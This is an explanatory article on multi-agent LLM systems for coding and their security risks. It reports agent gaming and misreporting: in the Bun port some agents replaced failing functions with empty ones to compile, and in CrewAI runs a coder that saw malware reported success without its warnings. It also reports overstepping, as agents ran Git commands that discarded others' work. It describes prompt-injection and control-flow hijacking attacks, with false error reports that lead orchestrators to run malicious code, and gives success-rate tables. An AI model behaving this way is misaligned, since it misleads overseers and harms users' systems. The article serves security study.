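# Why multi-agent LLM systems are used for coding, debate, games and role-play simulation, and what security risks follow

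## What a multi-agent LLM system is and why messages between agents matter for security

A multi-agent LLM system is a set of programs, each driven by a large language model (LLM), that read and act on one another's messages. People build these systems mainly in four settings: software teams, where one agent might write code and another test it; debate, where several copies of a model answer an exam question, read each other's answers and revise their own before the system picks a final one; games, such as the hidden-role game Werewolf; and simulated societies, such as a town whose residents are all agents. The benefits of the extra agents depend on these messages, which can also carry an attacker's influence from one agent to the rest.

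### From one model to several agents

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and continues it one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. On its own, the model produces only text, which somebody has to act on. An agent runs the model in a loop with instructions, memory and usually tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that its output can lead to actions. The AI developer Anthropic defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", a definition Simon Willison quotes with approval on his weblog.

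Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop out. At step $t$ the agent has a history $h_t$, which begins with the task description. A decision function $\pi$, in practice the language model, maps that history to an action $\alpha_t$; the environment $E$ returns an observation $o_t$; and an update rule $f$ appends both to the history:

$$\alpha_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(\alpha_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = f(h_t, \alpha_t, o_t)$$

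Anything a tool returns therefore becomes part of the text the model uses to choose its next actions. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists the risks this adds. A standalone model affects the world only through what people read, but an agent can run commands, send emails or move money, and a falsehood that enters its memory can distort later tasks.

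Suppose a company uses several agents to make its program work with the new version of an outside software library. A reader agent, which can only open web pages, goes through the library's documentation and writes a report on what has changed. A coder agent can edit the company's files and run commands. An orchestrator agent sits between them. It splits the task, chooses which agent acts next and reads the reports that come back.

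The pattern of who can message whom is called the topology. In this example it is a star, since every message goes through the orchestrator. If the reader wrote directly to the coder and the coder passed its work on to a tester, the topology would be a chain. If every agent could write to every other, it would be a mesh. Agents can also be connected without exchanging messages. If the reader saves its findings in a notes file and the coder opens it a week later for a different job, that file is shared memory, which is stored text that more than one agent can read, or that one agent writes and another later uses. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes systems with no orchestrator, in which agents coordinate only by reading and writing such a store.

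*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent LLM systems, defines them as systems with at least two participants whose outputs can affect one another through messages, shared memory, joint decisions or delegated tasks. The number of models does not matter, so two agents that run on the same model qualify if other participants can address each of them separately. A planner, a critic and a checker that all work inside a single participant do not count as a multi-agent system.

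### Reasons for using several agents

Division of labour is the most obvious reason to use several agents. An agent with too many tools tends to pick the wrong one, and Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that this problem starts at around twenty tools. Its example is an agent with more than forty tools for customer records, marketing and messaging, which the developer can replace with one specialist agent per platform. Dividing the work by job title seems less effective. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

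Another reason to use several agents is that each has its own context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. A model's answers can get worse as its window fills up. If a customer-support agent looks up an order itself, more than 2,000 tokens of order history stay in its window while it tries to diagnose a technical fault. A separate lookup agent can read the history and pass on only the 50 to 100 tokens the diagnosis needs.

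Several agents can also work in parallel, each searching a different part of a large question. Anthropic considers thoroughness the main benefit, ahead of speed, because multi-agent systems typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent and often take longer overall. In June 2025, Anthropic considered most coding tasks a poor fit because fewer of their parts can truly be done in parallel. By April 2026, it recommended teams of long-running agents for one kind of coding job, moving a large codebase to a new framework, with each agent handling a separate service.

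In independent checking, one agent tests work that another produced. The checker needs the finished work and a list of criteria, but not the history of how the work was produced. Anthropic warns that a checker with no criteria beyond "good" approves whatever it receives, and that checkers often declare success after one or two tests. The checker may also not be fully independent. Yang and colleagues note that agents with the same model, prompt or sources can agree for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is right.

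Researchers sometimes study groups of agents to see whether they form coalitions, deceive one another or settle on a shared norm. A better single agent can't replace the group in these studies. Ten of the 44 security evaluations that Yang and colleagues examined use deception games or negotiations.

In practical uses, the gains from adding agents depend heavily on the task. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four multi-agent designs in 260 configurations, holding prompts, tools and computing budget equal. Relative to a single agent, the multi-agent designs ranged from 80.8% better on financial analysis, which divides neatly into parts, to 70.0% worse on a planning task whose steps depend on one another. Extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent already solved more than about 45% of a task. A developer who adds agents therefore takes on the security risks even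 when performance doesn't improve.

### Why a model cannot keep data and instructions apart

These security risks start with the way a model receives text. The developer's instructions, the user's request, a web page and a report from another agent all reach it as one sequence of tokens. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with databases. A programmer can write a database query so that the engine never executes text from a customer's name field as a command. A prompt has no equivalent protection. Developers can label some passages as data and train a model to give instructions more weight than anything inside those passages, but these methods only make the model less likely to follow commands hidden in the data.

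Prompt injection exploits this with text that a model treats as an instruction even though it did not come from the party the model works for. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system, for instance as a user who wants to override the developer's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives in a file, a web page or a tool result. David C gives the example of a job applicant who, without access to the recruiter's system, hides a sentence in a CV telling the screening model to approve the candidate.

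Researchers can measure how well a model separates instructions from data. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes building this separation into the model's architecture, uses a test with 9,160 pairs of instructions and data. The tester inserts an unrelated instruction, called the probe, either among the instructions or inside the data, and compares the outputs. A model scores well if it follows the probe when it is among the instructions and ignores it when it is in the data. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), which introduced the first quantitative measure of this kind, examined nine leading models of the time and found no dedicated mechanism for this separation in any of them. Neither careful prompting nor fine-tuning produced a model that separated the two reliably and remained useful.

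Newer models have replaced those nine and resist crude attacks better. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that attackers have responded by borrowing from social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible pretexts. One attack from 2025 was an ordinary office email about a restructuring, with the harmful request among the action items, and it worked in half of the test runs. Such an email contains few suspicious phrases for a filter to detect. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the vulnerability, and advises developers to limit what a successful injection can do.

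### How a web page becomes a colleague's report

In the earlier example of the company with the new library, an attacker might add a sentence to the documentation page saying that the upgrade requires a setup script from a certain address. The reader agent includes this in its report, between two genuine steps. The orchestrator receives the report from one of its own agents, adds the script to the plan and tells the coder to run it. The coder runs it with access to the company's files, even though the attacker never contacted the coder directly.

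Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, trace this kind of failure to systems that treat one agent's message as trusted reasoning by default. Anthropic's document on how it wants its Claude models to behave says that an orchestrator should treat what its subagents return as information and should not obey instructions contained in it. A subagent, however, should treat the orchestrator as its operator or user, whose instructions do carry weight. The first rule is meant to guard against an attack passed from the reader to the orchestrator, though the document doesn't measure how often the models follow it. If the orchestrator fails to follow it, the coder receives the attacker's step as an instruction from an agent entitled to give it.

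The coder is what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a trusted component that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The usual precaution is least privilege, which means giving each agent only the tools and data that its task needs. The company followed it, so the reader cannot run anything. That did not help, because the reader's words reached an agent that can. OpenAI describes an attack as needing a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here, messages connect a source at one agent to a sink at another.

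The coder lacked provenance, a record of where a piece of text came from, kept as it passes between agents. Summarizing tends to remove this record. The sentence about the script began as a stranger's claim on a web page, became a line in a report, and then became a step in a plan. Yang and colleagues point out that every handoff in such a sequence can look valid, and that someone can detect the violation only by tracing origin and authority through the whole sequence. When the injected text also changes which agent the system calls next, and for what, the attack is called control-flow hijacking. This is more serious than changing a single agent's answer, which gives the attacker only what that agent can do.

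### Where an attacker can stand

The edited web page is one of four starting positions in the review by Yang and colleagues.

- Outside content: the attacker controls a page, file or service that the system reads.
- The user's seat: the attacker types into the system as an authorised user. Direct prompt injection starts here.
- A member agent: the attacker controls one or more of the participants. In the example this could be a reader agent that the company rents from a dishonest supplier. An agent whose behaviour an attacker controls or has redirected is a compromised agent.
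- Shared infrastructure: the attacker controls something the agents depend on in common, such as the store that holds the notes file, the software that routes messages, or the orchestrator itself.

An attacker's position determines where their influence begins, but not how far it spreads. Two attackers who each control a member agent may differ greatly in power if one can write to shared memory and the other can only cast a vote. An attack can also move between positions. For example, a web page can redirect the agent that reads it, which then acts as a compromised agent. In 42 of the 44 evaluations, the membership was fixed before the run, so there is much less evidence about systems that agents can join or leave during a run.

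### When a failure is a multi-agent failure

A single agent with a browser and a command line might have read the same page and run the same setup script, so the story does not prove that the company should have used one agent. A failure in a multi-agent system is not necessarily a multi-agent failure, and Yang and colleagues distinguish four ways in which interaction can affect one.

An inherited failure stays much the same when the agents don't interact. If the single agent runs the script as often as the team does, the team has inherited its model's weakness. An amplified failure can happen without interaction, but interaction makes it more likely, longer-lasting or more damaging, or spreads it further. One example is a self-copying prompt, an injected instruction that also makes the receiving agent pass it on. It can mislead a single agent, but it needs other agents to spread.

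Some failures arise only when pieces of information are combined. One web page might give an address and another might contain an instruction to run whatever is at that address. Neither does harm alone, but together they become dangerous when the orchestrator merges the reports that contain them. To show this, an experimenter has to test each fragment separately as well as the two together. Finally, some failures can occur only between agents. If two reviewer agents secretly coordinate their votes on the coder's work, their votes are no longer independent, and a single agent cannot fail in this way. To study this kind of failure, the experimenter must keep the group and change how its agents are connected, for instance by cutting the channel between the two reviewers.

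The setup-script attack looks strongly amplified when the team is compared with the reader agent alone, which can't run anything, but it may turn out to be inherited when the team is compared with a single agent that holds all the tools. The second comparison is fairer for a developer choosing between a team and a single agent, because the job requires both browsing and running code. It could also favour the team, since a cautious orchestrator might reject a step that a lone agent would carry out. Yang and colleagues stress that the same architecture can raise or lower risk in different conditions.

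Few studies settle whether a failure depends on interaction between agents or would also occur in a single agent. Studies usually measure the attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the attacker reached the goal, but some benchmarks count compromised agents or messages instead, so their percentages may not be comparable. Even a well-defined rate provides little evidence about the effect of interaction without a single-agent baseline. Of the 21 evaluations in the review that concern inherited or amplified failures, six also ran the attack against a single agent. The other fifteen show that the attack works on the system they tested, but not whether one agent would have failed in the same way.

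## Software development by teams of agents

Software development is a good setting for comparing teams with single agents, because tests can show whether a program works. Software companies also already divide the work into jobs such as writing requirements, designing the system, programming and testing. The first well-known agent teams copied these jobs.

### MetaGPT's simulated company

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) models a small software company with five roles. The Product Manager turns the user's request into a requirements document that lists the features and describes what users will want to do. The Architect turns that document into a design that lists the files, the data structures and the order in which the parts call one another. The Project Manager splits the design into tasks, the Engineer writes the code, and the QA (quality assurance) Engineer writes tests for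 it. Each role consists of a prompt with a name, a goal and constraints, plus tools such as web search for the Product Manager and code execution for the Engineer.

The agents exchange documents in fixed formats instead of chatting. Hong and colleagues compare free conversation to the game of telephone, in which a message changes a little each time somebody repeats it. Agents publish their documents to a shared message pool that every other agent can read. Each agent subscribes to the kinds of document its role needs and starts work only when all of these have arrived. The Architect, for example, waits for the requirements and mostly ignores the QA Engineer's output. Although the work passes from one role to the next, the Engineer can read the original requirements in the pool instead of relying on the Architect's version of them.

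In early versions, agents checked code only by reading it and overlooked errors. Hong and colleagues therefore added a loop in which the Engineer writes unit tests (small checks of individual parts of a program) and runs them. If a test fails, the Engineer compares the code with the requirements, the design and its record of earlier attempts, then revises and retests the code until the tests pass or it has retried three times. The loop raised the share of problems solved by 4.2 and 5.4 percentage points on two standard sets of programming problems.

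### One small program, from request to tests

An appendix to *MetaGPT* follows one program through the company. The user asks in a single line for a Python program for drawing an image, but the requirements document printed below the request describes a colour meter that shows the numerical value of the colour under the mouse pointer. The diagrams and the finished program are named "Drawing App", so the appendix seems to mix documents from two runs. The sequence of handoffs is still clear.

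The Product Manager sets three goals (a friendly interface, accurate values and immediate updates), writes user stories and compares five existing colour tools. The Architect chooses Tkinter, Python's standard toolkit for windows and buttons, plans four files, and writes under "Anything UNCLEAR" that the requirement is clear. The Project Manager makes each file a separate task. The Engineer then writes a short file for choosing colours, which creates a button that opens a colour-selection window and stores the user's choice, with black as the default. The QA Engineer writes two tests. One checks that a new colour picker starts as black, and the other sets the colour to white and checks that the picker returns white.

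These tests would pass even if the program could not draw anything or read a colour from the screen. As printed, though, the test file would not run, because the line that imports the colour picker is commented out. A complete set of company documents is therefore weak evidence that a program does what the user asked.

### ChatDev's conversations in pairs

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) organised the same kind of work as a series of conversations between two agents. Its three phases (design, coding and testing) are divided into five subtasks: design, writing the code, completing it, reviewing it by reading, and testing it by running it. In each subtask, one agent gives instructions and the other proposes solutions. A reviewer might tell a programmer to remove an endless loop, and the programmer would send back a revised version. A subtask ends when two revisions in a row leave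 the code unchanged, or after ten rounds.

Only the agreed solution passes to the next phase. This keeps each agent's context short, but the later agents don't see why the earlier ones chose that solution. Qian and colleagues also let the assistant ask for details before it answers, such as the exact name of a missing software package. They added this step because vague instructions often led to incomplete or unusable code.

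### What the 2023 scores showed

MetaGPT, using GPT-4 as its model, solved 85.9% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, on the first attempt. Hong and colleagues compared this with 67%, the score OpenAI had published for GPT-4 alone. But in their own runs, GPT-4 alone scored 72% with a plain prompt and 81% when a script extracted the code from its response. MetaGPT's lead is about 19 points over the published score and about 5 points over the 81% score.

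On larger programs, each of the two papers ranked its own system first. Hong and colleagues used seven tasks, among them simple games, and rated how well the programs ran on a scale from 1 to 4. MetaGPT scored 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25. Qian and colleagues used their own collection of 1,200 software requests and multiplied three measures to get a quality score:

$$Q = \text{completeness} \times \text{executability} \times \text{consistency}$$

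Completeness is the share of programs without unfinished placeholder code, executability is the share that compile and run, and consistency is how closely the code matches the request in meaning. The product of the three was $0.560 \times 0.880 \times 0.802 = 0.395$ for ChatDev and 0.152 for MetaGPT. Qian and colleagues ran every system on GPT-3.5, which may explain part of the reversal. Hong and colleagues tested MetaGPT on five tasks, and its rating fell from 3.8 to 2.8 when GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4.

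Both groups also tested whether the roles helped. On two tasks, an Engineer working alone produced programs that received the lowest possible rating and needed ten manual corrections on average. Four roles working together produced programs that received the highest rating and needed 2.5 corrections, but the cost rose from $0.92 to $1.39. When Qian and colleagues removed the role descriptions from the prompts but kept the conversations, ChatDev's quality score dropped to 0.221. Without the instruction to prefer graphical interfaces, for instance, the programmer wrote programs that users could operate only by typing commands.

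That last result suggests that some of the benefit came from extra instructions, which a developer could also give to a single agent. The single agent in the ChatDev comparison, GPT-Engineer, was also a weak baseline. It wrote each program in one step, could not test and repair it, and used about 7,200 tokens per program, compared with ChatDev's 22,900. These early experiments therefore cannot separate the effect of having several agents from the effects of more instructions, more tokens and feedback from tests.

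### Porting Bun in 2026

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger project. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. He used teams of agents to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which he chose because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. He estimated that a small team of engineers would need a year for the job, which took 11 days with about 50 automated workflows. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of its model Claude Fable 5, so this is an employee's account of his company's product.

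Sumner first discussed the project with Claude for three hours, producing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Agents then compiled a table of how long each piece of data must stay in memory, with two reviewers checking each proposal. Sumner read both documents and tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two reviewers looked for errors and a fourth agent applied the corrections. The reviewers didn't see the translator's reasoning and were instructed to assume that the code was wrong.

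In one case, a reviewer saw only the changed lines but still found a serious memory error in code that had compiled successfully. The new code called an outside library to close a connection, which the library would do a moment later. Rust would free the connection's memory immediately, so the library would use the freed memory and then try to free it again.

The agents also interfered with one another's work. About two minutes into the full run, several agents working in the same copy of the project ran commands in the version-control program Git that set aside or discarded uncommitted changes. Sumner banned these commands and divided 64 agents among four copies. Later, when he asked the agents to make everything compile, some replaced the failing functions with empty ones. Others wrote long comments to justify workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a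 paragraph of explanation. When the workflows produced bad code, he changed their instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days and that fixing the compiler errors, around 16,000 by Sumner's count, took about 12 hours. Most of the remaining time was spent getting the program to run and pass its tests. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and within the 11 days the tests passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Willison later found the names of 563 Rust files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which indicates that Anthropic is shipping the Rust version of Bun.

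The port is good evidence that one engineer can direct many agents through a large job, but Sumner did not try the same job with a single agent. The project also suited a team unusually well. Each of its 1,448 files had a working original to copy, and Bun's existing test suite, with about a million checks, was written in TypeScript, so it worked on the Rust version too. A new program has no original to copy and, at first, no tests.

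### How agent teams fail

To study failures across many teams of agents, Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces (records of what the agents did in a run) from seven frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 modes, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) names ChatDev as one of the frameworks. The modes fall into three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives each category's share of failures and attributes these shares to an analysis of just over 200 traces.

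| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 41.8% | An agent disobeys the task specification, repeats steps or loses the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | An agent withholds information, ignores another agent's input or fails to ask for clarification |
| Checking the result | 21.3% | The team stops too early or checks its work incorrectly |

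Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not remove all of these failures, because a badly organised team can fail even when its members are capable. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives this some support. It applied the same categories to newer models on investigation tasks that did not involve writing software. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect checking occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Repeated steps occurred in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones, so a frequent fault isn't necessarily the reason a run fails.

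The possible failures also depend on how the team is set up. Most of the systems behind the 14 failure modes had a common orchestrator and workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep their context private and work for different people. These agents have no shared conversation to lose, but one may never discover that another has the ability it needs.

Many of the 14 failure modes could be inherited from single agents, which can also disobey a specification, repeat themselves or stop too early. Finding out which ones are inherited would require comparing single agents and teams on the same tasks.

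### Teams against single agents on the same tasks

Kim and colleagues made such a comparison with models from 2025 and earlier, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their four team designs differed in which agents could message each other. Independent agents worked separately, and the system simply joined their outputs. Centralized teams had an orchestrator, decentralized teams had agents who discussed the task directly with each other, and hybrid teams had both. The changes below are relative to the single agent's average score, so a fall from 0.522 to 0.506 is −3.1%.

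| Task | Single agent's score | Best reported team result | Worst reported team result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +80.8% | +57% |
| Research on the web | 0.318 | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 0.629 | +5.6% | −11% |
| Repairing real software | 0.522 | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 0.344 | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 0.568 | −39.1% | −70.0% |

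Financial analysis benefited because one agent could study regulatory filings while others studied news and a company's operations, and the orchestrator could combine their findings. In the crafting game, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting was necessary and the other two jobs just added messages.

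For software repair, all four multi-agent designs scored below the single agent, but most of the differences are small. Kim and colleagues tested each design on 20 tasks with each of eight models, for 160 runs per design. The centralized team's gap of 0.016 corresponds to fewer than three of those runs, and the independent agents' gap of 0.078 corresponds to about twelve. On this evidence, agents that work separately and have their outputs joined without checking are worse than a single agent at repairing software, while a centralized team does about as well as one agent but costs more to run.

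The teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent, with hybrid teams at the top of that range. Kim and colleagues say the budgets were equal, but they define this as equal total steps in one passage and equal total tokens in another. If they matched steps, the teams had more tokens and still did no better on software repair. However, each team member had fewer steps of its own, which makes a long sequence of dependent actions harder.

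The same experiments produced an error amplification figure of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized teams. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, so they do not mean that a team fails seventeen times as many tasks. When Kim and colleagues divided the team's failure rate by the single agent's, they got ratios of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

A second comparison suggests that how a team divides coding work matters more than its size. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, an older model, 50 ordinary programming tasks in several arrangements. A single agent solved 58%. An orchestrator working with one executor, the agent that carries out the actions, solved 70% when the orchestrator saw the result of each action before choosing the next, and 56% when it sent a complete plan and received no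 feedback during the work. Teams of two to four specialists, with jobs such as design, coding, review and testing, solved between 38% and 48%.

Frequent feedback seems to help, but splitting a small program among agents with different job titles seems to hurt, much as it did in the planning experiment that Anthropic described. However, the rise from 58% to 70% is a difference of six problems out of 50. These results also help explain the good scores of 2023. Each HumanEval problem requires one short function, and Kim and colleagues note that several agents can correct one another's mistakes on such problems. Repairing an existing program, by contrast, takes many steps, and a mistake in one can affect the next.

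The Bun port took many steps too, but most of its files and errors could go to different agents, and all the results could be checked against the same tests. A team makes the most sense when the parts of a job are largely separate and an objective check can catch mistakes. When every step depends on the one before, a single agent usually does better and uses fewer tokens.

### What a coding team puts within an attacker's reach

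A coding team has to run programs to test its work. In MetaGPT, a false requirement on a web page could pass from the Product Manager to the Engineer, much as the setup script passed from the reader to the coder in the earlier example. The repair loop offers little protection because the Engineer checks failing code against the same requirements.

Agents that run code can often obtain credentials, because their commands usually run under an existing user account and can read any passwords or access keys available to it. An attacker who obtains a key can keep using it after the agents have finished, until someone cancels it. Sumner describes limiting the memory and processor time of the processes that ran Bun's tests, and which other processes they could see. These limits stop a runaway test from taking over the machine, but they don't prevent a program from reading a key and sending it elsewhere.

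The repository, where a project keeps its code and the history of changes, is also exposed. Bun's agents could save changes there and send them to the project's server. The loss of work at the start of the port was an accident, not an attack, but it showed that agents with ordinary permissions can destroy others' work. A harmful change that passed review and testing could do more damage, because it would reach people who download Bun and users of Claude Code.

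Reviewers may miss such a change if they rely on documents from earlier in the process. Hagag and colleagues point out that executors often receive narrow instructions and reviewers may judge a result without seeing the whole task, which can also let a user divide a harmful request among specialists. In the Bun port, hiding the translator's reasoning kept the reviewers from accepting its justification, but they checked the code against the translation guide and the memory table. If an attacker had inserted a false rule into either document, both reviewers could have approved harmful code that followed it.

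## How an untrusted file or message can take over a team of agents

In the examples so far, the attacker changed the content of the work, for instance by adding a false requirement or an extra setup step. An attacker can also imitate the messages that agents use to coordinate, to influence which agent acts next. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested this form of control-flow hijacking on three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT.

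### Content and coordination reports

Triedman and colleagues distinguish data from metadata in the messages between agents. Data is content, such as the text of a file or the summary of a web page. Metadata is information about how the work is going, such as an error message, a progress update or a notice that a task is finished. An orchestrator relies on metadata to choose the next step. For example, if a reader agent reports that a spreadsheet is damaged, the orchestrator might ask a coder agent to repair it.

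Teams are useful largely because they can adjust in this way, whereas a program with a fixed sequence of steps would stop at the damaged spreadsheet. But both kinds of information reach the orchestrator as text, often in the same message. A file can therefore contain a sentence that looks like an error report about the file, and the orchestrator cannot reliably tell whether the computer or the file's author produced it.

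### How a false error report redirects the team

Suppose a user asks a team to show the contents of a file that arrived by email. The attack takes four steps.

1. The orchestrator asks the reader agent to open the file.
2. The reader finds a program in the file, preceded by text that imitates an error message and presents running the file as the remedy.
3. The reader passes the false error to the orchestrator as the result of its attempt.
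4. The orchestrator treats the error as an obstacle to the user's request and calls the agent that can run code, which starts the attacker's program.

Triedman and colleagues define the attack by its effect on the action trace, the list of what each agent did and in what order. If $A_i^{\alpha}$ stands for action $\alpha$ by agent $i$, and $\sigma(d')$ for the act of reading the attacker's document $d'$, a hijacked trace has the form

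$$A_1^{\alpha} \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow A_n^{\sigma(d')} \rightarrow \text{attack trace}$$

The agents do their normal work until one of them reads $d'$, and then carry out actions the attacker chose until the end of the run.

The attacker has no authority over the user's computer, and the reader cannot run programs. But the orchestrator trusts the reader's reports and is authorized to call the coder. Triedman and colleagues describe the reader as a confused deputy because it turns an outsider's request into what looks like a report from another agent. The coder is also a confused deputy, as in the earlier example of the setup script. It is unlikely to question the order, since subagents typically carry out an orchestrator's instructions without checking them independently, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026).

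The attack can succeed while each of these agents does only its job. The reader's job is to report errors, the orchestrator's is to work around them, and the coder's is to run code.

### Tests on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT

The three frameworks choose the next agent in different ways, and AutoGen offers several. Triedman and colleagues tested three of AutoGen's options: Selector, in which an orchestrator picks the next agent; Magentic-One, in which the orchestrator also keeps a written record of the task; and Round Robin, in which the agents take turns in a fixed order. They tested CrewAI with its default orchestrator. For MetaGPT, they tested the Data Interpreter, which runs code in a notebook, rather than the simulated software company.

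They ran these systems on four models from 2024, though only the two OpenAI models worked with CrewAI. They wrote three versions of the false error and two versions of the user's request, and ran each variant ten times. The attacker's program was a short, undisguised script that would give an outsider remote control of the machine. To measure success safely, they changed the code-running agent to write a harmless marker to a file instead of running the script.

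In the main test, the user asked about a web page that led the team to download and run a file. The table gives the attack success rate for each system and model. The last two columns, which are not split by model, show two comparisons. In one, older prompt injections were placed in outside content, and in the other, the user openly asked the team to run such a script. For CrewAI, both figures come from GPT-4o alone.

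| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Older injections | Open request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | not tested | 1% |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 1% | 6% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 0% | 50% |

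Triedman and colleagues report averages of 45% to 64% for the five systems, but those for AutoGen look too low. They give 58%, 64% and 58% for its three options, while the results in the table average 67%, 70% and 77%. The lower figures match the averages for a simpler attack that uses a file already on the user's computer, so the two sets of averages were probably swapped.

The GPT-4o results show most clearly that a false error can get around a refusal. When the user openly asked for the malicious script, teams running on GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never completed the request. When the same kind of script arrived behind a false error, they ran it in 58% to 90% of cases. The Gemini models never refused the open request, so their results are weaker evidence of this effect.

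The success rate also depended on how the attack was delivered. On AutoGen, the attack succeeded only 19% to 22% of the time when a single page contained both the false error and the program. It succeeded 27% to 36% of the time when a page showed the false error only as a screenshot, with no text for the agent to read. On CrewAI, the attacker's instructions could also make the team compile a profile of the user from private data and send it out. With GPT-4o in every role, this worked in 37% of runs that began with a local file and 27% of runs that began with a web page.

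In tests by Triedman and colleagues, injections that imitated a coordination report worked far better than three older injection templates, which had near-zero success rates. The researchers conclude that control-flow hijacking is a different threat from indirect prompt injection. Results from three older templates are too narrow to support that conclusion, and a false error in a file is itself an indirect prompt injection in the usual sense. The tests also don't show that a team is easier to hijack than a single agent with the same tools, because all the comparisons used teams.

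### Warnings that never reached the orchestrator

In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised that the script was malicious and wrote warnings next to the code, but it reported success to the orchestrator without passing the warnings on. The orchestrator then told it to run the code. In an AutoGen run, the coder refused to produce malicious code, so the agent that reads files wrote a malicious script itself. It added a comment that nobody should run the script, but a third agent ran it.

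When a single agent notices a danger, the warning is already in its context when it chooses the next action. In a team, the agent that notices the danger may not be the one that decides, so the warning has to be passed on. Better reporting between agents would not have prevented every attack, though. In another CrewAI run, the orchestrator itself reasoned that executing the file might be unsafe. It tried a safer way of reading on a dummy file, then went back to the attacker's file and executed it anyway.

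One AutoGen team ran a malicious file that the user had not asked about. The user had asked about a harmless file in the same folder, and after describing it, the agents explored the folder and found the malicious one. Triedman and colleagues present these as individual cases and do not report how often such failures occur.

### Requests from a user and from a peer agent

Newer models have replaced all four models in these tests, but the attack did not disappear. In July 2025, the security company Trail of Bits published working demonstrations built with Google's Agent Development Kit. In one, described in *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, a web page plants a false user preference in the web-browsing agent's memory. The attacker's influence outlasts that task because, when the user later asks about a different page, the preference makes the browsing agent send any code on that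 page to another agent that can run it.

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models current in July 2025, including Claude 4 Opus, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tried three ways of getting each model to install malware. In the first, the user gave the command directly to an agent that could use a command line. In the second, the same kind of agent found the command hidden in a document while answering an innocent question. In the third, an agent without a command line found the hidden command and passed it to a second agent that had one.

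They tested each model with six malicious prompts, running each prompt up to three times, and counted the model as vulnerable if it ran the malware at least once. By this measure, 94.4% of the models were vulnerable to the direct command, 83.3% to the document and 100% to the request from a peer agent. One success in as many as 18 runs was enough, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often an attack would work. The detailed results, which record whether each model ran the malware for each prompt, give a better idea.

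| | Direct command | Hidden in a document | Through a peer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable models, out of 18 | 17 | 15 | 18 |
| Successful pairs of model and prompt, out of 108 | 80 | 63 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Opus, successful prompts out of 6 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, successful prompts out of 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, successful prompts out of 6 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 4, successful prompts out of 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
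| GPT-4o mini, successful prompts out of 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Across all models, the rate rises only from 74% for the direct command to 81% through a peer agent. For a developer, comparing the document with the peer agent is fairer, because both attacks start with the same kind of poisoned file and only the number of agents differs. In that comparison the rate rises from 58% to 81%, which is evidence that adding an agent amplifies the failure. The increase comes mainly from models that otherwise resisted. GPT-4o mini ran the malware for every prompt by every route, so a second agent could not raise its rate.

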